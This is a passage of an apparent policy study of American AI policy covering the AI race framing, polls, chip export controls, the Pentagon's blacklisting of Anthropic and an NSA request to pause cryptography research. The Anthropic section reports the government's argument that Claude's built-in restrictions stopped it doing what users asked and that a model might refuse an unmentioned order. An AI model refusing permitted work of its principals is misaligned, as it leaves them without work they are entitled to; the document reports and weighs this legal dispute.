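Biden was one of the people the commission was trying to persuade, and he received its final report soon after taking office. Two and a half years later, he signed an order that described AI mainly in terms of risk. Taken alone, the order suggests that he did not accept the commission's way of talking about AI, but his chip controls of 2022 and his memorandum of 2024 were closer to its view.

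The two researchers considered whether the party in power explained the difference, since most of the threat-based documents dated from Trump's first term, but they called the evidence inconclusive. Trump's 2019 order on AI had a section on protecting the American advantage, while his 2020 order on the government's own use of AI mostly followed risk logic. Their newest texts are from 2024, so they could not test the idea on Trump's second term.

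The counts by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also have a more basic weakness, because a document can score high when its subject is military, whether or not the writer accepts that the nation is in danger. The Congressional Research Service, which gives Congress nonpartisan analysis, scored 43.7 percent on "militarization" for the 2020 edition of its report on AI and national security, four times the commission's score. But its analysts were describing military uses of AI, and in 2018 they had reported that experts disagreed about how much those uses mattered. The sample also cannot show how common such language was across the government, because they chose government documents that dealt with national security, technological risks or emerging threats.

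In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) coded more than 4,100 paragraphs from 63 AI documents on the government's own list of key strategic papers, published between 2016 and 2020. He looked for passages that presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or geopolitics.

| Frame | Documents that contain it | Documents in which it is the most common |
|---|---|---|
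| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Rivalry with other countries was a familiar argument by 2020 but rarely the main one, even though Trump was president for most of the period. Officials usually used it to support research spending and faster adoption. Schiff found that they treated ethics similarly, often presenting public trust as a way to get people to use AI.

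His sample probably understates the race framing, because it comes mostly from executive agencies and leaves out congressional hearings. He also coded all the paragraphs himself, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. But his method has the advantage that the government, rather than the researcher, decided which documents were important.

Schiff also recorded whom officials wanted to hear from, and found that 57 of the 63 documents mentioned experts and only 13 mentioned public opinion. When officials discussed the public, they mostly wanted to educate people about AI or win their trust, which suggests that few thought they needed the public's agreement on a national strategy.

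### The same race in three capitals

Officials in other countries could also accept the race framing, which would help make it true. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the AI arms race"), Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) summarize a study they carried out with Daniel Lambach of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union.

Schmid and colleagues found few signs of an arms race in the strict sense. Chinese officials occasionally wrote about AI weapons such as "killer bees", and American officials about military capabilities, but all three governments more often described AI as a key technology with broad economic and social effects. Their aims mixed security with growth and prestige. The researchers therefore prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", meaning a contest for technological leadership between networks of companies,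 governments and universities that also cooperate.

The United States came closest to treating the contest as zero-sum. American officials stressed leadership and relative advantage, while the EU more often said cooperation could benefit everyone. All three governments played down how much their industries depended on foreign partners. On this evidence, officials had accepted the leadership claim far more fully than the claim that they were in an arms race.

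The American papers that Schmid and colleagues cite date from 2018 to 2021, before the chip controls and ChatGPT. Governments also write published strategies partly to impress investors and foreign rivals, so these documents are reasonable evidence of how a government wants others to see its AI policy, but weaker evidence of what its officials believe.

### How much the press repeated it

Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 that a Google search for "AI arms race" had returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and now returned more than 50,000. Journalists were also writing much more about AI in general, so the increase does not show whether the race framing was taking up a larger share of the coverage.

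CSET, the Georgetown center that had made the case for controlling chipmaking equipment, tried to measure how often the press described AI as a competition between countries or companies. *Mainframes* covers more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles that used this description kept growing, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015, two years before Eric Schmidt compared China's AI plan to Sputnik. Most of the writers used the idea to explain events. Those who used it to call for action in the United States came mainly from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon, which were also the sources of most of the early claims about a race.

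For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources from 2012 to 2020. They compared four ways of writing about AI: as a competition, as a source of killer robots, as an economic gold rush and as the end of work. Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 1,702 framed it as a competition, more than twice as many as for any other frame. In 2020 the competition frame was about as common as the other three combined.

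The competition frame was still rare, appearing in 1.3 percent of that year's articles on AI. More than 95 percent of all the articles used none of the four frames, and many were financial news. Imbrie and colleagues think that outlets for general readers had settled on the competition frame while specialist ones had moved on to more varied coverage, though such small numbers support this only weakly. They worry that this pattern could make cooperation on safety harder.

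The search also counted articles that were not about rivalry with China. It looked for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "battle", "arms race" and "strategic advantage", so it included competition between companies. Competition articles mentioned Google more than any other organization. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, accounted for 509 of the 1,702 matches, or 30 percent, and many of those were probably companies advertising their products. The search would also have missed articles that described the race in other words.

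Some scholars of Asian American history argue that American journalists covering the AI race tend to present China and the West as irreconcilable civilizations, repeating the 1980s fear of Japanese industry. They rely on selected passages, so they cannot show how common such writing is. If they are right, the framing may be hard to reverse, because a government can change its policies to calm a rival but cannot change its people's culture.

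These studies suggest that most journalists had not adopted the race framing by 2020. They had heard the claim and sometimes repeated it, but they mostly covered AI as a business story. Neither CSET study extends to the years when ChatGPT, the chip controls and DeepSeek drew much more attention to the competition with China.

### What Americans think about the race

Most Americans agree that the competition exists. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 85 percent of adults in a 2025 Gallup survey agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, and 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than others. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to succeed the congressional commission.

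Support is weaker when pollsters ask how much leadership matters. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not important at all. Pew surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026, after presidents, senators and chief executives had been talking about the race for years.

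Age and party made a large difference:

- Only 26 percent of adults under 30 called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 56 percent of those aged 65 and over.
- The figure was 54 percent among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 34 percent among their Democratic counterparts.

The gap between the parties may show that Republicans listened to Trump, or that people who already cared about national strength tended to vote for him.

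Pew Research Center also asked which country was ahead. Only 12 percent named the United States, while 36 percent named China, 18 percent thought the two were level and 33 percent were unsure. American companies had most of the world's AI computing power at the time, so those who named China believed in a gap that the evidence did not support, as many Americans had with the missile gap. But most people did not treat American leadership as urgent.

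RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) argued that the public and the White House were "in sync" on competing with China. In the spring of 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Seventy-two percent chose 6 or higher, including 37 percent who chose 10. Seventy-two percent also rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher.

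In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND inferred that worry about China came from people's general view of that country. If so, speeches about AI may have drawn on a fear the audience already had, as Balzacq's account of securitization would suggest. RAND did not ask what people would give up to win, so its survey can show agreement with the Trump administration's goal but not with its policies.

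Gallup found a similar limit in Americans' support for developing AI weapons, which depended on whether other countries had developed them first. This is a defensive version of the military claim, closer to Work's goal of deterrence than to Schmidt and Work's later goal of winning.

### Safety rules even at the cost of the lead

Officials who oppose regulation argue that it would hand the lead to China, and several pollsters have asked the public to choose between regulating AI and staying ahead. Some of these pollsters, or their clients, had an interest in the answer. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. America's New Majority Project is a conservative polling group. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) presents surveys by Swartz's own firm, Change Research. Public First, another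 polling firm, and Fox News asked related questions.

| Survey | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% for standards, 8% for none |
| Fox News | Protect the public or promote innovation | 80% for protection, 19% for innovation |
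| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead, or the reverse | Majority for stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project | Limits on AI or the fastest possible development, after hearing about the threat from China | 50% for limits, 33% for speed |
| Public First | Stay at the technological frontier, or develop AI responsibly even if a country like China leads | 43% for the frontier, 35% for responsible development |

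The largest majorities for regulation came from questions that did not present losing to China as the tradeoff. Few people will say they oppose safety when the only apparent downside is somewhat slower development. Public First named China and found more support for staying ahead, but the alternative it offered was "responsible development", which is vaguer than a rule. Swartz also named China and still found a majority for stricter rules among 2,702 registered voters. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even with that tradeoff. Question wording clearly matters, but only one of the six surveys found more support for staying ahead than for caution.

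America's New Majority Project came closest to testing whether the race argument persuades people. Its survey asked respondents for their preference on AI development, raised the possibility that China could become the world leader in AI, and asked again. Support for the fastest possible development rose from 19 to 33 percent, a large effect for a few questions. But half the respondents still wanted limits after hearing the argument. The survey also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so part of the change may have come from asking again.

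Other surveys found similar views. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, a large majority of voters doubted the case for racing China without regulation at home. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported similar findings from a survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers who fear that AI will replace them. In a July 2026 YouGov poll, 63 percent of Americans, including 56 percent of Republicans, thought that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2 percent of Americans thought that it was advancing too slowly.

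Although Schmidt's organization exists to help the United States win the competition, its partnership with Gallup produced some of the clearest evidence of public opposition to light regulation. Vigers and Lall found that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favored keeping the rules, and that 72 percent of all adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release. But Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, so the supporters could include both people who want banks to protect customers' data and people who want every frontier model licensed.

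Polls also tend to make opinions look firmer than they are. Gallup's next survey, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), found that 68 percent of adults considered themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 percent a year earlier, which still leaves about a third who know little about it by their own account. Someone who prefers safety rules when a pollster asks may never think of the issue when voting.

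### Agreement among officials without the public

The public accepted part of the claim. Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI, but they do not conclude that the government should drop safety rules. They are more willing to support measures aimed at China. Swartz found in a March 2025 Change Research survey that most voters wanted to slow China's AI development, and Public First found majority support for restricting exports of advanced AI technology. Securitization theorists usually ask whether an audience accepted a claim as a whole, but for AI the answer depends on the measure, because an audience can accept one and reject another that officials justify by the same threat.

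Floyd's distinction between accepting a threat and taking measures against it is somewhat useful here. By that distinction, the public has moderately accepted the threat and has also accepted export controls as a response. The officials who wanted lighter regulation acted without the public's agreement.

They could do so because few of their measures needed public support. The Commerce Department can restrict chip exports under its existing powers, and a president can revoke an earlier president's order by signing a new one. Voters had no direct say in either decision. For these measures, they had to persuade only a few dozen people in the White House and the agencies, much as the Gaither committee had to persuade only Eisenhower in 1957.

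However, saying that officials were the only audience that mattered is a problem, because a researcher who picks the audience after the event can always find one that agreed, and the theory would then explain every outcome. Researchers can avoid this by identifying whose consent a measure legally needs before checking whether they gave it. A chip rule needs the consent of officials, while a statute needs that of Congress, whose members are elected by the voters these surveys sample.

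It is also hard to tell whether the claim persuaded officials. A senator who opposed regulation before anyone mentioned China may now give China as his reason, but his position is the same. Word counts cannot show whether the claim led anyone to accept something they would otherwise have refused. Better evidence would come from officials who changed their votes or policies after hearing the claim and gave it as their reason.

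Without public support, policies that rely on the race framing are easier for the next president to reverse. In December 2025 Trump used an executive order against differing state AI laws, so members of Congress did not have to vote against rules that most of their constituents want. Congress did vote in 2022 to pay for chip factories, but that did not require voters to give up any protection.

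## The exceptional measures that the security claim has justified

Officials have cited national security to buy software, to stop companies from selling chips and to ask laboratories to halt research in mathematics. Critics of securitization theory complain that nobody can measure which of such steps are "exceptional". Three tests make the word more precise:

- The need test: did the measure depend on the security claim, so that the people whose consent it required would otherwise have refused?
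- The procedure test: did officials skip steps that normally come first, such as a vote, a period for public comment or a hearing?
- The review test: did officials act where courts, Congress and the public could not find out what they had done, or could not reverse it?

A measure can meet one test and not the others. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge may close the bridge that afternoon without a hearing, which meets the procedure test. The closure doesn't meet the other tests, because any town would accept it and a shopkeeper who loses trade can challenge it in court. The procedure and review tests need care because Congress has written speed and secrecy into some security laws, so officials can obey such a law exactly and still avoid the scrutiny that a rule on factory smoke would face.

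### How the chip controls work

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the main controls on 7 October 2022. It scored each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs per second by the number of bits in each operation. Companies needed a license to sell China any chip that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and officials would usually refuse to grant one. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 4,992. The newer H100 scored nearly 16,000.

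BIS applied the rule to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which covers almost all advanced chips, including those from Taiwan. It also restricted sales of equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, much as Khan had suggested at CSET in 2019. American citizens and permanent residents needed a license even to help such factories.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and so needed no license. It made a similar version of the H100, the H800, which DeepSeek later used to train its models. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange limit and began to count performance per square millimeter of chip. It also extended the rules to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and required licenses for dozens more countries, to stop resale. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368,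 just under a new threshold of 2,400. The H20 was slow at training models but had enough fast memory to run them well.

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. Under the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and about twenty other countries could buy almost nothing. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Poland, each had a quota through 2027 equal to about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies had ways to buy more. BIS also planned to require licenses for exporting the trained parameters of the most powerful private models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations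 with the countries that had quotas.

The chip controls clearly meet the need test, since Washington would hardly bar its own companies from selling a commercial product in one of their largest markets for any other reason. Whether they meet the procedure test is less clear. BIS put its rules into force before the public could comment, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows this. The same law blocks most of the lawsuits that companies use to challenge other regulations, and it keeps license applications confidential. Congress had given earlier export rules similar protection for decades. The chip controls were unusually broad, but BIS's routine work was already hard to review.

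### Selling chips to the rival

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20, which stopped its sale to China and cost Nvidia about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and canceled orders. Trump reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for these sales, including a limit on Chinese orders relative to American ones and tests by an independent laboratory in the United States.

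These sales are hard to reconcile with the view that Washington has fully securitized AI, because a government that believes its survival depends on staying ahead should not sell its rival the means to catch up. Supporters of the sales, including David Sacks, argue that Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia leaves Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, with fewer customers and less money to improve. They see selling chips one generation behind the best as a way to win the competition with China.

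That argument is coherent, but it does not explain why the government took a share of the revenue. A sale that weakens China needs no surcharge, and charging 25 percent does not make a sale safe if it endangers the nation. The surcharge suggests that Trump saw chips at least partly as a source of revenue and leverage in trade talks. It also fits the leadership claim, in which market share is a prize, better than it fits a fear for the nation's survival.

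A government's willingness to sell to a rival shows only how serious it thinks the threat is, however, and it can underestimate the danger. In 1946 Britain sold Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied them, and the copies powered the MiG-15 fighters that British and American forces faced in Korea four years later.

The sales departed further from normal procedure than the ban did. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law forbids charging a fee for an export license. The administration later avoided the problem by collecting its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips entered the United States for testing.

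### The defense bill of 2026

Congress is trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. In July, sponsors moved three chip measures into the annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's protest. In November, a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), predicted that allegations of spying at Nvidia would help the measures pass. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to include all three, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

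- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies that rent such chips in foreign data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
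- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules.

At a 2026 hearing, Jim Banks, who sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, reminded Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his. The White House supported Nvidia, and the measure dropped out of the previous year's defense bill. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reports that Nvidia expanded its export control compliance program days before the hearing.

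These provisions rest on the security claim, but Congress is adopting them by an ordinary vote, and the 30-day window would add a check that the existing controls lack. Putting them in a must-pass bill spares members a separate vote on each, though. Congress seems to have accepted the threat from China more fully than the president has, even though the president speaks of it most often.

### What the controls have achieved

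The controls have probably contributed to the large American lead in compute. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output. American companies also spend far more on data centers, so some of the gap would exist without the controls. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

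The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. A person quoted in a Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said some estimates put the gap at only 90 days. Chinese companies bought many chips before each new rule took effect, rented others abroad and smuggled more. Researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Huang acknowledged the smuggling at the 2026 hearing.

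In forecasting that Chinese factories would fall far behind, Khan assumed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would all stop supplying equipment. The three governments restricted only the best machines, and Chinese factories kept buying older ones, which they used to make 7-nanometer chips by 2023. ASML still expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The results so far are therefore little evidence of whether the policy Khan described would work. The MATCH Act would come closer to that policy.

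The controls also had the costs he listed. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Chinese regulators encouraged the decline by telling companies to avoid the H20, which weakens the argument that chip sales would keep China dependent. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

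### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon also used a security law against an American AI company. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the fall of 2025, it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

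On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let it exclude risky suppliers. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) noted that one of the decisions was dated 3 March but did not reach the company until 19 March.

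Two courts reviewed the two designations and reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and misused the law. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three measures. The government first argued that Anthropic might keep a back door into its software, then conceded that Anthropic had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than other AI models.

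Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", and she gave most weight to the government's own conduct. Days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to treat the company as essential to national security. Immediately after the ban, the Pentagon was still trying to reach a contract.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. He rejected the retaliation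 claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had acted on the company's refusal of a contract term, not its opinions.

The law defines a supply-chain risk as a danger that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade association. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor that enforces a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a security risk. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting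 in court arguments* (2026).

The government's strongest argument is that an army needs to know its tools will work in wartime, and a model trained to weigh values might refuse an order that no contract mentions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued for the America First Policy Institute that a supplier may criticize the government and decline its business, but should not control lawful military uses of a vital product. This is a good reason to buy from someone else but a weaker one for a ban that also covers contractors' other work, especially as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Lin also found that Anthropic could neither technically enforce its usage terms nor see how the military used Claude. In a 2025 case that the government cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model.

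The designation meets the need test, because a customer who dislikes a contract cannot normally blacklist the seller. It also meets the procedure test. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon passed over ordinary procurement channels and used a law agencies had rarely invoked. The designation only partly meets the review test. Judges examined both decisions and Lin struck one down, but the law upheld in Washington allows only one court to hear such cases, and judges there deferred to the military. MeriTalk reported that in April the same panel had declined to suspend the designation "during an active military conflict". The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October.

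The race with China had little to do with this dispute. Trump accused the company of endangering American troops. Treating AI as a race with China would normally make a leading American developer an asset to protect. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act fits that view better than his decision to ban the company.

### The NSA's request to stop research

In the second half of 2026, AI companies told the government that their unreleased models were making unexpected progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages. That summer, Anthropic had followed the usual process in publishing an attack on an experimental digital signature scheme. The company said it warned the scheme's designers privately, gave the government an advance copy and then released the details.

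The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, and to confine later work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Reuters reported that Anthropic had stopped such work in October and Google in November. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering security clearances for AI researchers who do sensitive cryptography, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

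VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime". Publicly, Trump's June order had made government access to new models voluntary.

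The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had restricted access to the findings. They said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". They saw no immediate threat to the public and endorsed the government's call to adopt newer encryption, which the weaknesses do not affect. They also agreed with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, although Reuters reported that both companies had slowed their own research. The reports of the pause rely on anonymous sources, but they come from several news organizations, and neither company has denied the pause.

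Some secrecy about such a flaw is ordinary, because publishing it before anyone can repair it helps criminals. Most researchers would accept a delay without any argument about competition with China. They would be much less likely to accept an intelligence agency deciding who may study a branch of mathematics. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Sam Altman sided with the government, calling code-breaking research a special case in which officials are right to decide who sees what.

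The NSA has tried something similar before. In the late 1970s it worried that academic cryptographers would expose its methods, and in 1981 a committee of scholars and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily submit papers to the agency before publication. Most researchers kept publishing. The government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption software also failed, partly because programmers abroad could write it too. The 2026 request may last longer because only a few companies have models this capable, but Chinese developers may be only months behind them.

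The NSA's request meets all three tests. The agency relied on the security claim, used no public rule or hearing, and kept the matter secret for weeks. Because it was a request, companies and researchers had no formal order to challenge in court.

### Ordinary policy under a security label

Project Maven and the 2022 chip-factory subsidies were ordinary policies labeled as security measures, since the Pentagon and Congress had other reasons for them and followed the usual procedures. The faster data center permits in Trump's Action Plan are another example, since governments often speed up construction they want.

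| Measure | Depended on the security claim? | Skipped ordinary procedure? | Shielded from review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2017 | No | No | Partly, because some details were classified |
| Chip-factory subsidies, 2022 | Partly | No | No |
| Chip export controls, 2022 and 2023 | Yes | Only by the standards of other regulation | Mostly |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Yes | Only by the standards of other regulation | Mostly, though the next administration dropped it |
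| H20 and H200 sales to China, 2025 and 2026 | No | Yes, in the revenue-sharing deals | Partly |
| Chip provisions in the 2026 defense bill | Yes | No | No |
| Designation of Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly, because two courts heard challenges |
| NSA request to pause cryptography research, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

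## Advocacy coalitions in American AI policy

In 2025 Trump banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the ban within three months. The danger from China had hardly changed, but people who agreed about that danger were pressing him for opposite decisions. Securitization theory explains little about which side will win such a contest, whereas the advocacy coalition framework deals directly with these disputes. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, two American political scientists, developed the framework in the 1980s because they thought existing accounts of policymaking neglected scientific information and the many years that policies take to change.

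### How the framework works

*The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) defines a policy subsystem by a topic, a territory and the people who actively try to shape policy there. Earlier researchers had focused on legislative committees, government agencies and interest groups. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also counted scientists, consultants, nonprofit groups and journalists. A licensing officer at the Commerce Department, an Nvidia lobbyist and a researcher at CSET therefore all belong to the subsystem for American AI policy.

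Nobody can weigh every fact about a complicated subject, so people rely on their beliefs to decide which facts matter. These beliefs have three layers:

- Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far the state should interfere in markets.
- Policy core beliefs concern a single subsystem: how serious its main problem is, what causes it and who should act.
- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the score at which a chip needs an export license.

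People give up secondary beliefs, such as where to set a technical limit, most easily. When Nvidia designed the A800 to fall outside the 2022 chip controls, the Commerce Department rewrote the limits but kept the policy of restricting chip exports.

An advocacy coalition consists of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their work, whether by only exchanging information or by carrying out a joint plan. Most policy subsystems contain between one and five coalitions, and the theory predicts that the lineup will stay fairly stable for about a decade. Coalitions compete with six resources: legal authority, public support, information, supporters they can mobilize, money and skillful leaders. Legal authority matters most because the people who hold office control the policy.

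People also remember defeats better than victories, so they tend to overrate their opponents' power and malice. Sabatier called this the "devil shift". It helps hold a coalition together, because allies who fear the other side exaggerate the danger of doing nothing. After Trump won the 2024 election, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation, published *America Is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). The essay acknowledged that Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order, but still warned that a sweeping regulatory regime was taking shape. On the other side, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon called the White House technology office "basically captive" to technology billionaires, according to *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell 2026). Bannon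 had some grounds, since one of the office's senior advisers had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm. Researchers have to measure a group's influence before they can say its opponents exaggerate it.

Policy-oriented learning is a lasting change in beliefs that comes from experience. Allies often learn from one another, usually in ways that confirm what they already thought. Opponents learn from each other less often, and are most likely to do so when the conflict is moderate, because people ignore trivial disputes and become defensive in bitter ones. They are also more likely to learn from each other in a forum that professionals respect and on questions that data can settle. Data can show how many advanced chips Huawei makes, but not whether a larger lead over China is worth a higher risk of losing control of AI. Policy brokers, whose main concern is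 to keep conflict within acceptable limits, can carry ideas between coalitions.

A change to the core of a policy requires at least one of four things:

- A shock from outside the subsystem, such as an election or DeepSeek's release of R1.
- A shock from inside it, which tends to put more blame on the people in charge. One example is the discovery by American companies in 2026 that their own models could find weaknesses in encryption.
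- Learning that changes what a coalition believes.
- A negotiated agreement, most often after a "hurting stalemate", in which both sides find the present situation unacceptable and have nowhere else to pursue their aims.

None of these is enough by itself, because some coalition still has to take advantage of the opportunity.

Negotiations over a national AI law in the spring of 2026 show why agreements are difficult. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*, reports that child-safety groups wanted the strongest possible protections, while supporters of rapid development wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-industry group Build American AI, said that including protections for children was the only way to win the child-safety groups' support. But a stalemate hurt both sides less because they had alternatives to a deal.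 Child-safety groups could turn to the courts, where juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles had just found Meta liable for harming young people's mental health, and the industry could hope for more help from the president.

### What critics dispute

Weible and Nohrstedt concede that researchers know little about how a coalition turns an opportunity into policy. They also report mixed evidence on whether coalitions stay stable and on when opponents learn from each other.

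The layers of belief are hard to separate in practice. Sam Altman suggested licenses for powerful models in 2023 and opposed requiring government approval in 2025. A defender of the framework could say that licensing was a secondary belief, which he gave up to protect a policy core belief in American leadership. If he had continued to support licenses, the same defender could have called licensing a policy core belief. Researchers can avoid this problem only by classifying beliefs before they see which ones change.

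The framework also treats policy as the winning coalition's beliefs put into practice, which may understate the role of money. Nvidia's executives may sincerely think that selling chips to China helps America, but the company would profit from the sales whatever they thought. Weible and Nohrstedt partly allow for this by expecting leaders of groups that promote a cause to have less freedom to change position than leaders of groups that pursue material interests. That would help explain why Altman's public position moved more than those of most campaigners.

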